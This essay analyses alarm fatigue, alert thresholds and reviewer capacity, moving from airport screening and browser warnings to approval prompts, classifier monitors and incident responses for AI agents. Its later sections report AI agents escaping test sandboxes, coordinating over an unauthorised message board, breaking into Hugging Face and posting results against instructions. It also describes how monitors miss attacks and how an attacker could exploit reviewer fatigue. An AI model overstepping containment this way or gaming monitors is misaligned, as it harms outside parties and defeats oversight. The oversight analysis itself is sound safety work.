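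A bomb or a cancer surely justifies such an adjustment, but people find it hard to make. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that we have little voluntary control over this part of a search, so reminding ourselves that the target matters is not enough. Training does not remove the effect either. Researchers have found it in radiologists and US airport screeners.

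People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that appear least often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds a common kind of misconduct could therefore still overlook a rare one.

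For someone reviewing alerts, the prevalence of targets is the PPV. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, the monitor with a 1% false alarm rate sends reviewers 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are true. At the strictest threshold, it sends 160, of which 60 are true. If the miss rates from the 2005 experiment applied, reviewers would miss about 30% of the true cases in the first queue and 7% in the second, so they would find about 66 and 56 dangerous transcripts respectively. The lower threshold's advantage would shrink from 35 cases to about ten, and reviewers would have to read more than 60 times as many alerts. Nobody has established that the same miss rates apply to reading text, and the login experiment found no clear loss of detection when 14% of alerts were true.

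### Planted test images

Airports add false targets to counter the problem. Software places an image of a weapon or bomb in the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener whether they caught it. This makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they rarely get from real bags, and lets managers measure each screener's hit rate.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets in laboratory searches, including making them answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they made people more willing to report a target. There was little sign that people got better at telling targets from harmless objects.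 At an airport, this means opening more bags, which may well be worth it.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also examines planted test cases as a remedy for the effect, which it describes as stubborn. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted cases look useful, but a second reader may help as much.

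Planted cases can also take up a lot of reviewers' time. In the queue of 10,094 alerts, raising the share of dangerous transcripts from 0.9% to 10% would take about 1,000 planted ones. Raising it to 50% would take about 9,900 and nearly double the work. Planting cases only in short bursts takes less time. A modest number is enough to measure how many dangerous transcripts reviewers miss, even if it does not change how they search. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, though, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

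### Filters that reviewers do not see

Security centres increasingly use AI to shorten the alert queue before people see it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of software that removes alerts, ranks them, groups them into incidents or helps analysts investigate them. Designers of filters usually try to remove as many alerts as possible while discarding alerts for no more than a set share of real attacks, typically under 2%.

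One system in the survey reportedly reduced analysts' workload by more than 90%. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model at a company with over 50,000 employees, and it detected all 592 known attacks with two false positives. If results like that held up elsewhere, the PPV would be over 99% and analysts would have good reason to respond to alerts. But the 592 attacks can include only those that someone had identified, so the model may have missed others.

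Suppose a filter removes 90% of the 10,094 alerts in the transcript example, including 2% of the true ones. Reviewers then get about 1,009 alerts, of which 93 are true. The filter loses two true alerts but raises the PPV about tenfold, from 0.9% to 9%.

It is hard to confirm that the filter loses only two. Suppose it loses 20, which are among the roughly 9,085 alerts that nobody reads. If someone checked a random 500 of those alerts, they would find one on average, and there would be a one-in-three chance of finding none. Reviewers would have no reason to suspect a problem, because they would see a short queue with a good PPV. The poor filter may make their work more pleasant, whereas a poor detector would annoy them.

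A filter could remove alerts about real attacks for several reasons. Designers often train filters on analysts' past decisions, so a filter may learn to dismiss the same attacks that analysts dismissed. Attackers can also make an attack look like the alerts a filter removes, and Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of filters in real use seldom report defences against this. Networks change, so a filter that worked last year may not work now. Only a small share of the 87 studies tested their systems in working security centres, and many of the rest used public datasets that lack analysts' decisions.

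Analysts may trust a filter too much or too little if they cannot see why it removed an alert. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system for submarines that shows the crew fewer low-value alerts when they are busy. They warn against moving risk into an "unauditable gate", so their design saves everything the AI handles so that people can inspect it later, and regularly makes people review a sample. They have not yet tested the design, and random samples have the weakness described above when real attacks are rare.

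The same trade-off applies to monitoring AI agents. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend closer monitoring where an agent could do more harm. They point to Anthropic, which runs a check that needs little computing power on all traffic to its models, and a more demanding check on the small share that the first one flags. This reduced the extra computation its safety classifiers required from 23% to about 1%. OpenAI also filters alerts in layers before its staff review them. In such a system, a case that the first check misses never reaches the better one.

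Planted cases could test these filters more efficiently than random samples, if operators inserted them before the first check. With 100 planted dangerous transcripts, a filter that loses 2% of true cases would remove about two and one that loses 20% would remove about 20, so an operator could easily tell them apart. The test would also measure the filter and the reviewers together, since it would count dangerous cases that the filter passes on but a tired reviewer dismisses.

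## Browser warnings and approval prompts for AI agents

Security analysts and baggage screeners expect alerts, because finding the true ones is their job. A browser warning or a coding agent's request for permission interrupts someone doing something else, who has to answer yes or no before continuing. Saying yes takes a click or two and usually does no harm.

### Millions of browser warnings

Browsers warn people about sites that install malware, phishing sites that trick visitors into giving up passwords, and failures of SSL, which encrypts a connection and confirms that the site is genuine. Malware and phishing warnings come from a list of known bad sites and are almost never wrong. An SSL warning may mean that an attacker is intercepting the traffic, but it also appears when a site's owner has set up the encryption badly, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two cases.

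Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to about 25 million of these warnings in two browsers. The table shows how often they clicked through to the site anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL failure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In earlier laboratory studies, most people ignored SSL warnings, but many participants in one study said they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task. On their own computers, people obeyed most warnings of each kind, except Chrome's SSL warnings.

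People mostly obeyed warnings that were nearly always true and more often overrode those that could easily be false, as someone weighing the odds would. But the likelihood of a false warning doesn't explain why Chrome users overrode SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users did.

Some of that gap comes from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox remembered a site the user chose to trust, while Chrome repeated the warning every time. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. That person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although the behaviour is the same. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the figures leave those warnings out. Akhawe and Felt estimate that leaving them out could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

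The design of the warnings probably mattered too. Firefox's SSL warning showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title. It also took three clicks to bypass, compared with one in Chrome, but extra clicks don't seem to deter people much. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% made the third. Chrome's malware warning took one more click to bypass than Firefox's, but people bypassed it more often.

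Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about the most common SSL error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, but only 57% of warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common warning faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt think this is a sign of warning fatigue. They also suggest that expired certificates surprise users more because they often appear on sites that used to work.

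In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had obeyed or ignored a real warning. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as no longer noticing warnings, accounted for most of them.

### Habituation and disbelief

People may click through a warning because they read it and decide it is false, or because it looks like all the others and they don't read it. The second is habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. Habituation is one possible cause of alarm fatigue, and it can happen even if every warning is true. It should ease after a break or when the warning looks different. Disbelief should not depend on what the warning looks like, and should ease only when people learn that more of the warnings are true.

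*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on habituation. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour on each of five days and rated the severity of security warnings, seeing each one four times a day. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell with repetition. People's eyes also stopped at fewer points on the screen, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for warnings that changed in appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling as they opened.

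People may glance at a warning less often because they already know what it says, so fewer glances don't necessarily mean worse decisions. The second experiment measured decisions directly. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three little-known apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and tested them on these permissions before they started. About 37% of the lists included a risky permission.

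Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% after three weeks. When the design kept changing, the rate fell only to 76%. Each further warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and about 1.2% with the changing one. Rejections fell even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

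Both groups had equally good reason to believe the warnings, so the 21-point difference probably comes from the design. If so, habituation caused about two-thirds of the 32-point fall in the first group. The rest could be habituation that the changing designs failed to prevent, or disbelief, since students who installed a risky app would have noticed that nothing bad happened. At the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, so they had not forgotten which ones were dangerous.

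Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look different from the notifications, or require a different response, reduced this effect. But a new design can only get people to look at the warnings, and they have good reason to stop looking if they find that the warnings are nearly always false.

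### Permission to run a command

AI coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. These commands can delete files or send data elsewhere, so many agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change, shell command or network connection. These prompts were in effect alerts with a very low threshold, because they appeared whether or not the action looked dangerous.

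An approval prompt can be hard to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer has to work out both what a command will do and whether it fits the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how agents ask for approval and finds that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line, which gives users very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

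Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Careful users can have a high approval rate too. If 3% of commands were unwanted, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and part of its evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people have far more to disagree with in a plan than in a harmless command.

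Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like habituation, though the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the command. They were also working in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them, so people protecting their own files might do better.

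In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more problems and see more approval prompts.

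Some users turn off approval prompts, which could otherwise number in the hundreds per session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear (some reports involved both).

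### Sandboxing and automatic review

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code, and worried that prompts meant to provide oversight might be making users pay less attention. Its first remedy was a sandbox, in which the operating system prevents the agent from changing files outside the project or connecting to the network without permission. The agent can then work inside these limits without asking, which reduced prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

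A sandbox works even when nobody recognises an attack. In an internal test, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The researchers repeated the request 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so a monitor that looks for departures from the user's wishes would have had nothing to flag. Blocking the network connection would have stopped the theft. But a sandbox also interferes with legitimate work that needs the network or other systems, and someone has to configure each exception.

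Anthropic then built auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, need no review. For most other actions, a fast first check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second check reasons about the actions that the first one flagged. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

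On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But the second check also lets through some dangerous actions that the first one caught. How many dangerous actions the whole system misses depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the independent test that produced the last figure in this table. The other figures come from Anthropic.

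| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The planted commands that the 1,053 testers saw | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

In the ambiguous scenarios, many of the risky actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier. The 17% figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

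Auto mode can tolerate many false alarms because the agent usually deals with a block itself, so a false alarm only means that it has to make one more attempt. If one in 1,000 of the actions that the classifier reviews is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, a PPV of 17%.

In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier caught 937 dangerous commands and the testers caught 143. Only six of the commands the testers caught had got past the classifier, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 instead of 937. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have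 used the two for different work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If people tire, a monitor that sends them every doubtful action may protect them less than one that sends only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a simulated reviewer and 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe and 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Simple rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run automatically.

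Turan first assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The penalty is 1 for a needless review, 5 for running an action that needed approval, and 50 for running one that should have been blocked. Under these assumptions, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to send almost everything to the reviewer, because one missed catastrophe adds as much penalty as 50 needless reviews.

The next step is to let the reviewer tire. Let K be the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to fall. On the nth review, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is:

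R(n) = 1, if n is no more than K

R(n) = 1 − 0.02 × (n − K) after that, but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

If this reviewer gets all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer misses 52% of the dangerous actions: none in the first 25 reviews, an average of 41% in the next 40, and 80% in the last 60. Turan's simulation gives 57%, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the queue.

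Sending the reviewer fewer actions reduces fatigue, but some dangerous actions then run without review. The total missed is the number of dangerous actions that score below the threshold plus the number the tired reviewer approves. Turan calculates this total at each threshold and picks the threshold where it is lowest.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of miss trade off. It has 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the reviewer can again handle 25.

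| Actions sent to reviewer | Dangerous ones among them | Missed by monitor | Missed by reviewer | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 19 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

With 60 reviews instead of 40, the reviewer is shown one more dangerous action but misses about three more because of the extra work, so 40 is the best of the four settings.

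Turan's own results follow the same pattern:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by placing one malicious action after many harmless ones. Suppose there are 50 harmless actions and the monitor sends 88% of them for review. The malicious action is then the 45th review, and a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews has a 40% chance of approving it. If the monitor sends only 26% of the harmless actions, the malicious one is the 14th review and the reviewer catches it. At that rate, the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer started to tire.

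These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve, and Turan did not test any people. As Turan acknowledges, a model in which attention declines steadily with each review is bound to favour sending reviewers less than everything. The curve also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes at first, and it leaves out the overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues observed.

Anthropic's experiment suggests a very different curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. In the invented example, the reviewer would catch about three of the 20 dangerous actions when sent 40 actions, and about two when sent all 100. Sending fewer is still slightly better, but the reviewer misses most of the dangerous actions either way. For people like these testers, making each prompt easier to judge could matter more than finding the best number of prompts.

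### Letting a model choose the prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when a model removes routine requests first. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

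One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. For another group of 44, a language model approved eight actions itself and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond what the user had requested. Those seven actions made up 70% of the second group's prompts, compared with 39% of the first group's.

If people had responded to this difference as they did to PPV in the chemical-plant experiments, the second group would probably have refused more of the unrequested actions than the first. The second group refused 54% and the first refused 60%, a gap that could easily be chance.

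The prompts described each action in the same neutral words for both groups, so nothing in them marked an action as suspicious. Participants may not have realised that a prompt triggered by the model was itself a warning. They may also have welcomed some of the extra help, since more than 80% in each group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of having fewer prompts to review. Including the model's reason for flagging the action in each prompt would better test whether flags help.

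A third group of 35 people set rules before the agent started work for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow each kind, forbid it or ask to decide each time. In 114 of the 140 rules, they put off the decision by asking to decide each time, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of unrequested actions.

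### What a model's risk score means

A prompt could also show the model's estimate of how risky an action is, but this helps only if the estimate is reliable. In a test by Yan, a language model sorted 120 agent tools by what each one does, so that a system could apply a user's rules to them. If the model's stated confidence was below 0.6, the system asked the user instead of applying the rule.

When a rule should have blocked a whole category of tools, the model's mistakes let 14% of them through. Asking the user about low-confidence cases reduced this only to 11%, and raised the share of other tools that the system needlessly stopped or asked about from 4% to 7%. The model's confidence fell below 0.6 for only three of the 120 tools, although its labels fully matched people's for just 72.5% of the 120. The model was confident in most of its serious mistakes, so a confidence threshold could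 not catch those. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting experiment, confident errors also did lasting damage to people's trust.

The problem is mainly one of telling dangerous actions from safe ones. Yan does not report how well calibrated the model's confidence was, and Turan did not measure calibration. But the risk scores in Turan's simulation did a poor job of separating dangerous actions from safe ones in the hard cases. The monitor could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too. Claude Code's classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict, so a user who has to step in cannot tell a borderline case from a near-certain danger.

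Calibration also requires agreement about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 30% of the actions risky, while the cautious one labelled 64% risky. The same scores can't be well calibrated for both, so an operator would have to choose which standard to use before a stated risk of 70% had a definite meaning.

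## Alerts that OpenAI staff reviewed, 2025 to 2026

People can take an alert seriously and still do too little about it. At least twice, staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, looked into a true alert and chose a response that was too weak in hindsight.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account. Staff debated the case, but the company decided it did not meet the threshold for telling the police and did not contact them. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since changed its threshold.

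OpenAI used one threshold to choose which accounts a person would look at and another to choose which cases to report. This account crossed the first but not the second, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped.

It makes sense to set the second threshold higher, because a police report can do much more harm than a review. It exposes private conversations and may send officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. Suppose 1,000 accounts look equally alarming and one of the owners is going to attack people. Reporting them all would produce 999 mistaken reports and one that might save lives. That could be worth it, but only if the police can act on the reports. The police would be the next people responding to these alerts, and only one report in 1,000 would be true.

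Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. The public hears about the one account whose owner attacked people, but not about others that looked just as bad. To judge a new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many accounts fall on each side of it and how often a report leads the police to a real danger.

### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of this. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

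OpenAI also published a technical report with a detailed timeline. Staff had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network | Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
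| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents' activity had put an internal service out of action | Responders took the service offline and closed the gaps they found, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. That was two weeks after on-call staff let the run continue, and more than six weeks after the first team noticed something wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to stop the tests.

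The first employees known to have noticed the problem were members of the internal team, in May. OpenAI responded publicly in two documents on 26 August. It concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it writes "could have". Metz and Stone quote the milder version in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

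### Why the run continued

False alarms are the least likely explanation for the decision on 27 June. The responders investigated the alert, found its true cause, and discovered that the agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI has not said how many alerts the security tool usually raised, so a history of false ones may have made staff more relaxed, but they knew this alert was real by the time they advised against stopping the run.

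Under the earlier rule, people should respond when qL is greater than C. The responders knew that q, the probability that something was wrong, was close to 1, but they seem to have misjudged L, the loss that stopping the run would prevent. A better calibrated alert would not have corrected that mistake, because a calibrated probability measures how likely a danger is, not how bad it could become.

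OpenAI staff may have underestimated L because they expected agents in this test to behave like attackers. The task in ExploitGym is to exploit software, so a security tool monitoring the test will often detect behavior that looks like an attack. Suppose the tool would flag 95% of runs in which agents went too far and 90% of runs in which they stayed within the rules. L would then be 0.95/0.90, so an alert would multiply the odds of a real problem by only about 1.06. Security analysts face the same difficulty with benign triggers, which are alerts set off by legitimate activity.

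OpenAI has not explained the on-call staff's advice, so this explanation is an inference. It accounts for the first reaction to the alert better than the final decision, because a message board shared by agents meant to work separately was not part of the test.

Another incident at OpenAI, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), gives the idea some support. It involved a different internal model, built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of a task only to the company's internal chat, but it got around restrictions and posted them on a public website. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor before restoring limited access. Probing a network looks much like a cybersecurity test, but publishing results against instructions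 has no innocent explanation. The two cases differ in other ways, but this one shows that OpenAI staff were able to stop a model when they saw its behaviour as misconduct.

The evidence that the severity was unclear is more direct. OpenAI acknowledges that staff did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied about containing the models. On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a compromised service. They removed the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests two days later. That response is sensible for a software fault but works poorly against agents that will look for another one, and these agents found one within a day or so.

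Knowledge and authority also lay with different people. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board but did not stop the run. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July could presumably have kept the tests switched off, but OpenAI says that neither the message board's existence nor its significance was apparent to them. The team that had seen the first signs in May was apparently a third group. The tests could therefore continue even if each group made a reasonable decision based on what it knew.

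A rule for when to stop a run could have made up for this, because people can follow a rule without understanding everything a sign implies. OpenAI's remedies suggest that it lacked a clear one. It is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause a run or approve its restart. These behaviours include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by the end of June.

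Staff therefore probably carried on because they did not recognise how serious the behaviour was and had no rule that required them to stop anyway. They may have missed the severity because they expected test agents to misbehave. Confirming this would require a record of the responders' discussions.

### Pausing unless an alert is shown to be false

OpenAI announced a stricter rule in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

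1. Monitors look for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern.
2. If the system finds that an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

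Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone has established that it is safe to continue. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop.

The difference lies in the alerts that people cannot resolve in time. Take an invented set of 100 severe alerts, of which 10 are true:

| After 30 minutes | True alerts | False alerts | If staff pause only when they confirm danger | If staff pause unless they rule it out |
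|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as true | 6 | 0 | Pause | Pause |
| Still uncertain | 4 | 20 | Continue | Pause |
| Ruled out as false | 0 | 70 | Continue | Continue |

The new rule leads to 30 pauses instead of six. It stops four more dangerous runs but adds 20 needless pauses, so it is better when 4L is greater than 20C, meaning that the loss prevented by stopping a dangerous run (L) is more than five times the loss caused by a pause (C). Preventing a break-in at another company could easily justify the extra pauses if each one wasted a few hours of computing. They would be harder to justify if each one ruined weeks of training.

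The rule also changes the incentives for the person on call. An engineer who stops an important run because of a false alarm would usually have to defend the decision. Under this rule, the engineer has only done what the company asked, and anyone who lets the run continue has to justify it.

It still allows the old behaviour, because someone under pressure to finish a run may accept weak evidence as conclusive, and OpenAI "expects" a pause but did not at first enforce one automatically. The two half-hour limits can also add up to an hour. That delay is probably short enough for an incident like July's, since Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, but it may be too long for a faster attack.

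OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. By contrast, the Washington Metro's control system deleted minor alarms that nobody acknowledged.

### The September alert

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. Judged by speed, the system worked very well.

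Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that the quick alert let the team investigate while the run was still under way. It stayed under way for a long time. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Together, these reports give the following timeline:

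| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | A reviewer acknowledges the alert |
| 30 minutes | The time limit in OpenAI's August rule expires |
| About 2 hours 33 minutes | Someone stops the run |

If the monitor reached its verdict just within the 15 minutes, the run continued for just over two and three-quarter hours after the agent first got out. If the August rule applied, as it probably should have, staff missed its deadline by about two hours. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that it had assumed, in its safety case for the run, that the model could not reach the live internet.

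Staff had expected the run to stop by itself, and when it did not, they were confused about whether it should have. The failed automatic stop may have reassured them when it should have prompted them to act, which would mean they relied too much on the automatic system. A message saying that the automatic stop had failed and that the reviewer now had to act could have prevented the confusion.

The harm seems to have been small. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". The reviewer may have felt less urgency after seeing that the agent was doing nothing destructive. But the agents in July also spent days on seemingly minor activity before they broke into Hugging Face, so harmless behaviour in the first half-hour is weak evidence of what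 an agent will do later.

In May and June, OpenAI staff saw similar signs without stopping anything. After the September alert, the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. The September alert was no more accurate than the June one, so OpenAI probably responded more strongly because of what it had learned about the possible consequences, and because it was by then under public attention.

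Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the problem and restart quickly. The same question applies to the July response, when responders closed one set of gaps and the agents got out through another.

In November, OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room. HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds* reports that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to end the work. The delay comes from how the system stores permissions for busy traffic, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes offline.

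If most of the delay in September came from indecision, a central switch would have removed at most a small part of it. Two and a half hours is about 250 times as long as 35 seconds. The switch could still help people decide sooner, because they would no longer have to work out how to stop a particular run or wonder whether the command had taken effect.

### Four layers of monitoring

OpenAI's ordinary security tools had raised the alerts in June and July. They could detect strange activity on a network but not what an agent was trying to do. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but OpenAI had not run them on the tests involved in the breach. On 29 October it described an expanded system that covers such tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI explain the layers, each of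 which uses more computing power than the one before:

| Layer | What examines the agent | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small classifiers | Patterns in the numbers inside the model as it runs |
| 1 | A reviewer based on a language model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code to check evidence |
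| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript compared with network logs and other records |

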